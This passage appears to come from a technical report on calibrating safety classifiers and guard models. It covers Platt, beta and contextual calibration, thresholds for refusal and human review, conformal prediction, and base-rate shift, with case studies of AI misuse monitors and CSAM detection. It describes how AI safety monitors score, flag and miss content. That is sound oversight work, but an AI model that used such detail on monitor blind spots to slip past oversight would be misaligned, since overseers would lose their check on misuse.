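The parameter a mostly controls the adjustment to scores near 0, b controls the adjustment near 1, and c shifts all the scores. If a guard's low scores are accurate but its high scores are exaggerated, adjusting b can lower the high scores with little effect on the low ones.

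| Original score | Temperature of 2 | Beta calibration with a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 99% | 91% | 91% |

Both methods lower a score of 99% to 91%, but temperature scaling also raises a score of 1% to 9%, which would be a serious new error for a service where nearly all traffic is harmless. Beta calibration can leave a well-calibrated classifier's scores unchanged by setting a and b to 1 and c to 0. A Platt curve fitted directly to scores between 0 and 1 has no such setting, so it would distort scores that were already well calibrated.

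Kull and colleagues report that beta calibration is as easy to fit as a logistic curve and that it beat logistic calibration for AdaBoost and for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent. Neither classifier closely resembles a guard model, so the shape of the beta calibration curve is a stronger reason to use it for guards than these results are.

The choice between the five methods depends mainly on the kind of score and the amount of labelled data.

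| Method | What the team fits | Where it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | A slope and an offset | Unbounded scores, such as an SVM's, with few labelled cases |
| Temperature scaling | One number | A network that is too confident or not confident enough, equally for both verdicts |
| Beta calibration | Three numbers | Scores between 0 and 1 with different errors at the two ends |
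| Isotonic regression | A staircase with as many steps as the data support | Many labelled cases, including many harmful ones, and an unknown shape |
| Venn–Abers prediction | Two staircases for each new input | Decisions that depend on how well the data pin down the probability |

### Before and after on SVM scores

Platt compared the probabilities from an SVM followed by his curve with those from the same kind of kernel classifier trained directly with log loss. Across three datasets, neither method gave consistently better probabilities. The curve also often lowered the SVM's error rate, since it can put the 50% point at a score other than zero. In his experiments, that point was at −0.17.

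Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana ran a broader comparison in 2005. They found that Platt scaling worked particularly well for SVMs and boosted trees, whose scores have an S-shaped distortion. It was less useful for methods that were already well calibrated, such as logistic regression. Isotonic regression did better when there was enough data.

Rüping's *A Simple Method For Estimating Conditional Probabilities For SVMs* reports results before and after calibration on 11 datasets of 106 to 10,000 examples. The table gives average Brier scores from ten-fold cross-validation.

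| Method | Linear classifier | Flexible kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, fixed S-shaped formula | 0.0975 | 0.0946 |
| SVM, ten bins | 0.1201 | 0.0939 |
| SVM, fifty bins | 0.1301 | 0.1106 |
| SVM, capped straight line | 0.0933 | 0.0904 |
| SVM, Platt scaling | 0.0912 | 0.0770 |
| Logistic regression | 0.1000 | 0.0748 |

The fixed formula in the first row converts scores to numbers between 0 and 1 without using any labels. Fitting the curve to labels instead lowered the Brier score by 6% for linear SVMs and by 19% for SVMs with a flexible kernel. The formula and the fitted curve are both increasing functions of the same score, so they rank the inputs identically, and the whole gain comes from better calibration.

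Binning estimates the probability for a score as the share of positives among labelled cases in the same bin. Using fifty bins did worse than the fixed formula in both columns. The smallest dataset would have had about two examples in each bin.

The capped straight line was Rüping's own proposal. It converts scores between −1 and 1 to probabilities along a straight line, then caps the results at the shares of positives observed below −1 and above 1. Rüping reasoned that examples with a margin above 1 add no hinge loss, so nothing in training puts them in order. With the flexible kernel, Platt scaling had significantly better log loss than the capped line on five datasets and worse log loss on one. The scores below −1 and above 1 may have contained useful information, or the straight line may have fitted badly in between.

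One method, which fitted a separate curve for each predicted class, made the scores much worse. The probability could jump where the prediction changed, and the Brier score was about 0.60 with either kind of SVM. Always stating 50% would have given 0.25. A version with a single curve got 0.0915 with the linear classifier, close to Platt scaling. Calibrated scores therefore need their own check on cases that were not used to train the classifier or fit the curve.

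In the last two rows, the SVM and the logistic regression had the same kernel, a comparison missing from Duarte Silva's simulations. On log loss, logistic regression with the flexible kernel was significantly better than the Platt-scaled SVM on six of the 11 datasets and worse on none. With linear classifiers, logistic regression was better on four and worse on two, although its average Brier score was higher. Rüping tuned every classifier for accuracy, so both methods might have given better probabilities with other settings.

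According to the scikit-learn guide, a lower Brier score may reflect better resolution rather than better calibration, so these averages don't show which of the two caused the difference.

### Repairing guard models

Liu and colleagues also tried to improve the calibration of the guards in their 2024 study. For temperature scaling, they chose each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on all the other datasets. They had no separate validation data for most of those datasets, and a team that has just deployed a guard may have none either.

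Contextual calibration doesn't need labeled examples. The guard scores an input with no content, such as a single space, and the method treats any departure from equal probabilities as bias. For each new input, it divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the blank input, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Llama Guard, for example, gives a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe and 24.5% of being unsafe. The method therefore multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 75.5/24.5, or about 3, for every prompt, which raises a 30% probability of "unsafe" to 57%.

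On prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards, but by one percentage point or less for most of them. The largest reductions were from 22.9% to 20.0% for Llama Guard 2 and from 28.5% to 25.8% for the first Llama Guard. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the same two guards to 22.2% and 26.3%. Liu and colleagues concluded that contextual calibration was the more effective method for prompts.

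However, two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, and a third, XSTest, was used to choose the temperatures. The next table gives the average ECE on the other four.

| Guard model | Blank prompt rated safe | Before | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 19.6% | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 22.8% | 22.2% | 24.1% |
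| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 22.8% |
| Aegis Defensive | 29.4% | 18.8% | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1% | 14.8% | 16.3% | 14.9% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 21.3% | 20.0% | 35.7% |

On these sets, temperature scaling made almost no difference on average, and contextual calibration helped two guards and made three worse. The second column explains most of the pattern. Llama Guard 2 assigns a very low probability of "unsafe" to a blank prompt, so contextual calibration multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 90. This lowered its ECE from 30.3% to 14.8% on HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, but raised it from 13.7% to 39.4% on the OpenAI Moderation set, where most prompts are safe. WildGuard's multiplier is 199, which turns a 1% probability of harm into 67%.

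Contextual calibration treats a preference for one label on a blank input as a fault. This makes sense for sorting film reviews, where an empty review is neither positive nor negative, but a blank prompt really is harmless, so a guard that rates it safe is right. The method does suit a guard that rates blank prompts unsafe. Aegis Defensive gives a blank prompt a 71% probability of being unsafe, and correcting for that cut its ECE on the OpenAI Moderation set from 30.2% to 15.6%. A team can find out which kind of guard it has by scoring a single blank prompt.

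Contextual calibration looked even better on jailbreak prompts. It lowered Llama Guard 2's ECE from 59.6% to 35.0%, while temperature scaling only lowered it to 57.6%. But any method that pushes scores towards "unsafe" will look good on prompts written to extract harmful answers. Contextual calibration pushes Aegis Defensive's scores towards "safe" instead, and that model's ECE rose from 40.4% to 54.5%.

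For responses, temperature scaling was more reliable than contextual calibration. It lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The exception was MD-Judge, which had not been overconfident before scaling and whose ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration lowered ECE for two guards and raised it for seven, including MD-Judge, whose ECE rose to 33.3%.

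Liu and colleagues tested a third method, batch calibration, which divides each label's probability by its average over a batch of unlabelled inputs. This pushes the results towards an even split between safe and unsafe. It raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2% on 100 prompts that were all harmful. On ordinary traffic, it would instead raise the scores of harmless requests. If a well-calibrated guard's average probability of harm is 1%, batch calibration multiplies the odds of harm by 99, and a typical harmless request ends up at 50%.

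Temperature scaling might do better with labels from the traffic that the guard will handle. *WildReward* got its low ECE with a curve fitted to data of the same kind, though for a reward model. The experiments with guards mostly show that a temperature chosen on one dataset does little for another. Customers can't use any of these methods when a guard runs on a provider's servers and returns only a verdict. If the provider returns a score, even an unexplained one, they can fit a Platt or isotonic curve.

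### What a map of the score can't restore

Suppose a classifier trained with hinge loss has reached the lowest possible expected loss on two kinds of requests. Half the requests have a 55% chance of being harmful, and half have a 95% chance. Both chances are above 50%, so the classifier gives every request a score of 1.

All the requests now have the same score. In a large sample, 75% of them are harmful, so Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction all give about 0.75. Lin and colleagues cover this case in their proof. When all the scores are equal, many pairs of A and B fit equally well, but they all give the same probability. The table compares 0.75 with the true probabilities for 1,000 requests.

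| | True probabilities | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Probability stated | 0.55 or 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1475 | 0.1875 |
| Requests flagged at a threshold of 0.9 | 500 | 0 |
| Harmful requests among those flagged | 475 | 0 |

The calibrated score is right on average, and a reliability diagram would show one point exactly on the diagonal. A team that used the score to estimate how many of the 1,000 requests were harmful would get the correct answer, 750. But a team that blocks at 0.9 would block nothing, although half of the requests have a true probability of harm above 0.9. If it lowered the threshold to 0.7, it would block everything, including 250 harmless requests.

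The Brier score is worse by 0.04, the square of the 0.2 difference between 0.75 and each true probability. In the earlier split, the calibrated score has zero resolution, although 0.04 was available. The right threshold is 0.9 when the penalty is 0.9 for a false alarm and 0.1 for a miss. With those penalties, the total is 75 for blocking nothing and 50 for blocking only the 95% group.

Real SVM scores are rarely all equal, and calibration can use the differences that remain. Suppose the 55% requests score 0.98 and the 95% requests score 1.02. A Platt curve could separate them, but its log-odds would have to rise by 2.74 over a distance of 0.04, so an error of 0.01 in the score would double or halve the odds. The SVMs in Rüping's tests seem to have been far from this extreme, since Platt scaling with the flexible kernel came within 0.0022 of logistic regression's average Brier score.

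### Refitting the last layer with log loss

The two kinds of request may still differ in the features computed earlier in the classifier. In a neural network, the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of these features. A team with access to them can replace the last layer's hinge-trained weights with a logistic regression fitted to the same features, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

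In the example, suppose one feature u is 0 for the 55% requests and 1 for the 95% requests. Giving u any weight would not have lowered the hinge loss, because both kinds of request already had their best score. Under log loss, the best score is 0.20 + 2.74u, which the logistic link converts to 55% and 95%. The Brier score falls from 0.1875 to 0.1475, which no function of the old score could have achieved.

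Refitting need not make the classifier's verdicts much worse. *Kernel Logistic Regression* observes that hinge loss and log loss have similar shapes, since both grow linearly when an example is far on the wrong side of the boundary. Refitting doesn't slow down a linear layer either, though a kernel classifier would lose its sparseness. It takes only one training run, unlike a series of cost-weighted SVMs.

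The main drawback of refitting is that it needs more data. A Platt curve has two parameters, while a last layer with 4,096 input activations has 4,097. A team with 200 labelled cases could fit the curve but would probably overfit the layer, unless it can reuse the original training set. A penalty on large weights reduces overfitting, and the right measure for choosing its strength is log loss on held-out data. scikit-learn's tool for tuning logistic regression has used accuracy by default, which doesn't depend on how confident the predictions are. In version 1.11 the default will change to log loss, which scikit-learn's developers call "a much better default".

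If the refitted layer is still overconfident, the team can fit a Platt curve or a temperature to its scores, using another sample. Refitting won't help if the earlier layers no longer distinguish the two kinds of request. This can happen when a team has trained the whole network with hinge loss, because minimizing that loss doesn't require those layers to separate a 55% probability from a 95% one. The team would then have to retrain more of the network.

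To check whether refitting the last layer is worthwhile, a team can fit both a Platt curve and a new last layer, then compare their Brier scores on cases used to fit neither. If the new layer's Brier score is clearly lower and both are well calibrated, the classifier's original score had lost information that the features still contain. If the Brier scores are about equal, the Platt curve is the simpler fix.

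## Choosing a threshold for flags, refusals and human review

Even with a well-calibrated score, someone has to decide how likely harm must be before the system acts. That depends on how bad the two kinds of error are. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, both in the same unit. Acting on the request has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and letting it through has one of p × C_FN, so acting is cheaper when

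p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This is the threshold c from the discussion of proper losses, with actual costs in place of c and 1 − c.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The vaccine question has a 3% chance of harm. Refusing 100 people who ask it would produce about 97 false alarms, and answering them all would produce about 3 misses. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, those 3 misses are as bad as 297 false alarms, so the system should refuse. If a miss is only nine times as bad, they are as bad as 27 false alarms, so the system should answer.

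An ordinary SVM estimates where the probability crosses 50%, which is the right threshold only if the two errors are equally bad. A cost-weighted SVM can estimate where it crosses 1% instead, but the team has to know how much worse one error is than the other before training it.

When the threshold is low, it is roughly C_FP divided by C_FN, so an error in the cost ratio has about the same effect as a proportional error in the scores. A classifier that outputs 5% when the true probability is 0.5% will refuse about as many requests as an accurate one whose team overestimates the cost of a miss tenfold. Few teams could estimate their cost ratio to within a factor of two, so for a single decision there is little point in calibrating the scores much more finely than that.

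C_FN should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If nine in ten of the people refused would get the same answer elsewhere, C_FN falls from 99 to 9.9, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. Anthropic reasons in a similar way about software vulnerabilities. It wants to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix flaws that those models can find.

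### Adding human review

Human review gives the system a third option. Suppose a review adds a fixed loss r and the reviewer is always right. Reviewing a case then has a lower expected loss than letting it through when p is above r/C_FN, and a lower expected loss than blocking it when p is below 1 − r/C_FP.

With r = 1, C_FP = 10 and C_FN = 990, the system should allow requests with a predicted probability of harm below 0.1%, block those above 90% and send the rest to a reviewer. Without reviewers, the same C_FP and C_FN would give a single threshold of 1%. The review band shrinks as the review penalty r increases. It runs from about 0.5% to 50% at r = 5 and disappears at r = 9.9.

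### Setting the threshold from harmless traffic

Many teams set the threshold without writing down C_FP or C_FN. They decide what share of harmless requests they can tolerate refusing, score a large sample of such requests, and put the threshold where only that share scores higher. With 10,000 harmless requests and a limit of 0.1%, ten should score above the threshold.

The allowed false-positive rate usually depends on what users will tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited where the company could deploy it. At that rate, someone who sends 50 ordinary requests a day would be refused about once every five days, compared with about once every 40 days at the newer system's rate of 0.05%.

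Choosing a threshold to meet a target false-positive rate doesn't require probabilities. Cubing every score would also cube the threshold and leave each decision unchanged. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no rule with the same false-positive rate catches more harmful requests than a threshold on η, the true probability that a request is harmful. Any score that puts requests in the same order as η does equally well, however badly calibrated it is. But the score must rank requests correctly near the threshold, and training with hinge loss or using a guard that outputs only 0 or 1 can leave too many ties there.

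Harmless examples are also much easier to collect than harmful ones, because nearly all traffic is harmless. A team can even start from unlabelled traffic, but the harmful requests in it can push the threshold too high. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the threshold flags the top 0.1% of traffic, a perfect classifier would flag only harmful requests. An imperfect classifier with a threshold set this way would miss more harm than it needed to, because the harmful requests take up room meant for false positives. The team can fix this by labelling the few highest-scoring requests and removing the harmful ones from the sample before setting the threshold.

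Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, adds a guarantee for finite samples. For n harmless requests and an allowed false-positive rate of α, let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The threshold is the k-th lowest score among those requests, and the system flags any new request that scores above it.

If a new harmless request comes from the same traffic in random order, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k places, and the chance of that is at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is no more than α.

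With 999 harmless requests and α = 1%, k is 990. Nine requests in the sample score above the threshold, and the chance of flagging a new harmless request is at most 10 in 1,000. For α = 0.1%, the threshold is the highest score in the sample. With fewer than 999 requests at that α, k would be larger than n, and the method would flag nothing.

The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the team might have drawn. For a particular sample of 999 harmless requests with α = 1%, the true false-positive rate will probably be between 0.5% and 1.7%. For α = 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above 0.1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 requests, as in the earlier calculation for rare events. The guarantee also doesn't cover recall, since a classifier that produced random numbers would satisfy it.

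Some systems report the conformal result as a p-value, which is easy to mistake for a probability of harm. If four of the 999 harmless requests score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is (4 + 1)/1,000, or 0.5%. This means that about 0.5% of harmless requests score that high, not that the new request is 99.5% likely to be harmful. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and half of the harmful ones score that high. In a million requests, 500 harmful and about 5,000 harmless ones would score that high, so about 9% of these high-scoring requests would be harmful.

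A team with labelled harmful cases can apply the cost rule without probabilities by adding up the weighted errors at several thresholds. The next table does this for 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The middle row shows the classifier from the beginning. The last three columns give the weighted total when a miss counts 1, 99 or 999 times as much as a false alarm.

| Threshold | Harmful caught | False alarms | Miss = 1 | Miss = 99 | Miss = 999 |
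|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 20 | **60** | 3,980 | 39,980 |
| Middle | 90 | 198 | 208 | **1,188** | 10,188 |
| Low | 97 | 990 | 993 | 1,287 | **3,987** |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches seven more harmful requests and adds 792 false alarms, or about 113 for each additional harmful request caught. The move is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 113 times as bad as a false alarm.

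Every fixed false-positive rate implies a ratio for how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately. A team can find its own ratio by labelling requests that score just above the threshold. If 20 out of 400 are harmful, the team is accepting 19 false alarms for each harmful request it catches near the threshold. If it believes that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold is too high.

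When a classifier has a single threshold, and its traffic and the consequences of its errors are stable, setting that threshold directly is better than calibrating the full range of scores. Only the probability at the threshold is worth estimating in this case. Setting the threshold directly also requires fewer assumptions, and the team can check the result by counting errors.

### When the score has to be a probability

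A table of errors can handle a few cost ratios, so a policy change doesn't always require probabilities. The table becomes impractical when costs vary from request to request. A false alarm may matter more for a hospital than for someone testing the system, and a miss matters more for a request about a pathogen than for an insult. Each request then has its own threshold, C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), and the system needs a probability to compare with it.

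Several classifiers can also affect one decision. Suppose a request has a 1.5% chance of enabling a cyberattack, which would do 40 units of harm, and a 0.5% chance of encouraging self-harm, which would do 100. The expected harms are 0.6 and 0.5. If a false refusal does 1 unit of harm, neither risk justifies refusing on its own, but their total of 1.1 does. Adding them makes sense only if both classifiers' scores are probabilities. Separate thresholds would let this request through, and they also let false refusals accumulate. If ten classifiers each flag 0.1% of harmless requests, a system that blocks anything flagged by any of them could block up to 1% of those requests.

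A review queue for one kind of harm needs only a ranking. If reviewers can handle 200 cases a day, they can take the 200 with the highest scores. Google's Content Safety API, for example, gives each image or video a review priority, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*. A higher priority means the file is more likely to show child sexual abuse.

When different kinds of harm share a queue, the order should depend on the expected harm.

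| Case | Probability of harm | Cost of a miss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible insult | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Possible threat to a named person | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Question about growing a pathogen | 3% | 1,000 | 30 |

Sorting by probability would reverse the correct order of these cases. Ranking them correctly also requires an accurate estimate of the small probability. If the chance of harm from the pathogen question were 0.01% instead of 3%, its expected harm would be 0.1 and it would rank last.

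Some scores shouldn't go into such a queue. OpenAI's moderation service checks for harassment only in text, and if a developer sends an image alone, it returns a harassment score of 0. If that score were treated as a probability, the unchecked image would rank below every image or message that the service had checked.

To decide when to defer to a person, a system needs to estimate the chance that the person will be right as well as the chance that the model will be. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, study systems that hand over a case when the person is at least as likely as the model to decide correctly. If a guard has an 85% chance of being right about a message, the system should defer to a reviewer who has a 95% chance, but not to one who has a 60% chance because the message is a technical biology question. If the guard's confidence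 is 97% when it is right only 85% of the time, the system will keep cases that it should hand over, including those where the reviewer has a 95% chance of being right.

In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed an earlier method that treats "defer" as an extra class in a loss that resembles log loss. If the person is right with probability m, the ideal output for the extra class is m/(1 + m), or 0.43 when m is 75%. Turning an output q back into m gives q/(1 − q), which is more than 1, impossible for a probability, whenever q is above 0.5. q shouldn't exceed 0.5 at the ideal minimum, but real training often doesn't reach that minimum.

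Verma and Nalisnick tested this with an image classifier and a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. For 39.4% of the test images, the older method estimated the expert's chance of being right at more than 100%. With those estimates capped at 100%, the method's ECE was 7.58%.

Verma and Nalisnick's method trains a separate yes-or-no output to predict whether the expert will be right. With logistic loss, the sigmoid function turns that output into a probability. The ECE fell to 3.01%, and they found no loss of accuracy across their experiments, which included hate speech detection. Hinge loss would be a poor choice for this output, because the score that minimizes it shows only whether the expert is right more than half the time.

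### Self-assessment at a 1% false-positive rate

In October 2026, Anthropic described a system whose flags inform monitoring and human review. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation. According to *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens.

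On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, at a 1% false-positive rate. For high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%. Reporting the two figures separately roughly accounts for some misses being worse than others, as the cost rule would.

The 78% is measured against another classifier's flags, so harmful conversations that both systems miss don't lower it. If the stronger classifier also determines what counts as a false positive, some of the 1% may be correct flags. That is plausible because Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

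A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for refusals, since Anthropic had trouble deploying a system that refused 0.38% of traffic. That rate is more tolerable for flags that users never see, although a million harmless conversations would still produce 10,000 false flags. Reviewers could use the priority score to decide which flagged conversations to read first, which only requires the score to rank them well. The summary of the results gives error rates but no calibration figures, so a priority score shouldn't be read as a probability of misuse.

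Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its two-stage system for stopping jailbreaks. The first classifier can have a higher false-alarm rate because the exchanges it flags go to a second, more accurate classifier instead of being refused outright. If the first stage flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the second flagged 1% of those, the system would refuse only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. But the second classifier can't catch anything that the first lets through, so the first threshold should be low.

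### The wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 divide requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit for a security test | Block until Anthropic has better controls on access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
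| Benign | Fixing a known flaw in code | Allow |

Anthropic gave precautionary blocks a larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through. Widening the margin means lowering the threshold for blocking, which is the right change if a more capable model makes a miss more harmful. Under the cost rule, lowering the threshold from 5% to 1%, for example, would mean treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 19 times.

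Better classifiers can reduce the number of benign requests in the margin, but they can't distinguish legitimate from malicious requests in the high-risk category using the text alone. Anthropic points out that a legitimate security test differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorisation. Suppose 10% of the people who ask for a certain exploit are attackers. The true probability that a given requester is an attacker is then 10%, so a system with a 1% threshold should block everyone who asks. If identity checks identified a group in which only one person in 1,000 was an attacker, the same threshold would let that group through.

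Anthropic's description of the cybersecurity safeguards contains no error rates or calibration figures. Outsiders know which way the threshold moved, but without those figures they can't work out how many legitimate requests the wider margin blocks or how many harmful ones it stops.

Anthropic has published error rates for some other classifiers. It reported that its nuclear weapons classifier detected 94.8% of harmful queries in a preliminary test on synthetic data, with no false positives, and that 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Since all the errors were misses, about 73% of the test cases must have been harmful. Real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare, so the 96.2% figure is little help in predicting how the classifier would do in deployment.

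### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a free classifier that helps vetted organisations find child sexual abuse images that aren't yet in databases of known material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool but find roughly as many abusive ones.

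If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, leaving reviewers 480 fewer to check. Precision would rise from 10% to 19%, consistent with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. Raising the threshold alone would normally miss some of the abusive images, so the estimate suggests that the new classifier ranks images better.

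Early users measured different outcomes. Reviewers at fal, a platform for AI-generated media, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The 72% is the height of one point on a reliability diagram, but the mean score of those images is also needed to tell whether the point lies on the diagonal, where scores match observed frequencies.

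OpenAI recommends that higher-risk services have people review high-confidence or high-severity signals, using tools that limit reviewers' exposure to the images. To get access to the classifier, an organisation must be able to review flagged content and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American non-profit that receives such reports. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) gives this requirement and describes how the classifier works with Coop, ROOST's free software for managing reviews.

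Each organisation still has to choose a threshold that produces no more flags than its reviewers can handle. OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier to help with this choice. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the card gives substantial detail on the trade-off between precision and recall. A team can use those figures to estimate how many more abusive images a lower threshold would find and how many more harmless ones its reviewers would see. ROOST adds that the card explains why precision on real traffic can differ greatly from precision on the test set.

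The card also includes results by race, sex and estimated age. The main signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Its miss rate for Black children was 38.7%, which is 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test set resembles real life. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards and may have similar gaps. According to ROOST, performance was also weaker on images of the youngest children.

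The racial gap has two possible explanations, which call for different fixes. The classifier may score images of Black children too low, so that an image scoring 0.3 is more likely to be abusive if it shows a Black child. Recalibrating the scores for that group could then close some of the gap. Or the classifier may be worse at telling abusive images of Black children from harmless ones. A lower threshold would then catch more of the abusive images only by sending reviewers many more harmless ones, and more suitable training data would be the better fix. In either case, a separate threshold for each group would be hard to apply, because uploaded images don't come with the tags used in the test.

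Calibration results for each group would help distinguish these explanations. The OpenAI card's table of contents lists sections on offline and online evaluation, demographic performance and precision, but none on calibration, and the accounts by Rodriguez and colleagues and by ROOST include no calibration figures.

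## Why calibration can fail after deployment

A classifier can lose its calibration without anyone changing it, because calibration depends on the inputs as well as on the classifier. Suppose a guard model is calibrated on a test set in which half the inputs are harmful, so 90% of the inputs that score 0.9 are harmful. If its operator then uses it on traffic in which one input in 1,000 is harmful, about 0.9% of the inputs that score 0.9 will be harmful.

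### Correcting for a new base rate

Let π be the base rate in the calibration data and π′ the base rate in the new traffic. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input with score s is harmful are

P(s | harmful)/P(s | harmless) × π/(1 − π).

The first fraction compares how often harmful and harmless inputs get the score s. If it stays the same, only the second fraction, the prior odds, changes. Therefore

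new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

In the example, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/999. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 9/999, or a probability of 0.89%. The table gives the corrected probabilities for a classifier calibrated on data in which half the examples were harmful.

| Score | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
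| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed this correction in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* for classifiers whose training data don't match the class proportions of the real world. Better training doesn't remove the need for it because, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows, even the best possible classifier loses its calibration when the base rate changes.

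The correction also keeps any errors the scores already had. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), an error in the log-odds stays the same size. For example, if only 80% of inputs scored at 90% were harmful, their corrected score would be 0.9% when the true rate was 0.4%.

Precision falls with the base rate too. Anthropic's self-assessment system flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, 100,000 conversations would include 100 harmful ones, and the system would flag 78 of them along with 999 harmless ones. Its precision would be 78/1,077, or about 7%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models, gives the general formula:

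precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

For at least half the flags to be correct, recall must be at least (1 − π)/π times the false-positive rate, where π is the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) puts this minimum ratio at 99 for a base rate of 1%, and for one in 1,000 it is 999. The classifier in the example has a ratio of only 78. To reach 999 with the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.078%.

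Since teams rarely know the base rate precisely, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also recommends measuring the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, because the rate may be higher on harmless test cases designed to be difficult.

A team can also estimate the new base rate from unlabelled traffic, using a method from Saerens and colleagues. It starts with a guess, corrects every score for that guess, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Suppose a guard calibrated on data in which half the inputs were harmful gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, and 12% of new inputs score 0.9. The guess starts at 50%, falls to 20%, then 11%, then 7%, and eventually settles at 2.5%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift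 Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) found that this works well if the scores are calibrated on the old data first.

For rare harms, however, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in how the guard scores harmless inputs. The guard in this example gives 10% of harmless inputs a score of 0.9. If a new product raised that share to 12%, the method would estimate a base rate of 2.5% even if no inputs were harmful. Labelling a random sample is a safer way to estimate the base rate.

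### When the inputs themselves change

The correction assumes that the proportions of harmful and harmless inputs can change, but that the inputs within each class look as they did before. This is called label shift or prior probability shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the true probability that a given input is harmful doesn't, and from concept shift, in which that probability changes.

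Suppose that 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, and that 250 requests score 0.2, of which 50 are harmful. The operator then launches a product for biology students, who send 750 harmless questions that also score 0.2. Now only 5% of the requests with that score are harmful. The base rate has hardly changed, so the base-rate correction would lower the score only to 0.199.

A classifier that always gave the true probability would have scored the students' questions lower, but most calibrated classifiers don't do this. Even one that did would become miscalibrated under concept shift. If a service for vaccine laboratories opened to the public, the share of people who meant harm by the vaccine question could rise above 3% even though the question's wording stayed the same. A new content policy can have a similar effect because it changes what counts as harmful.

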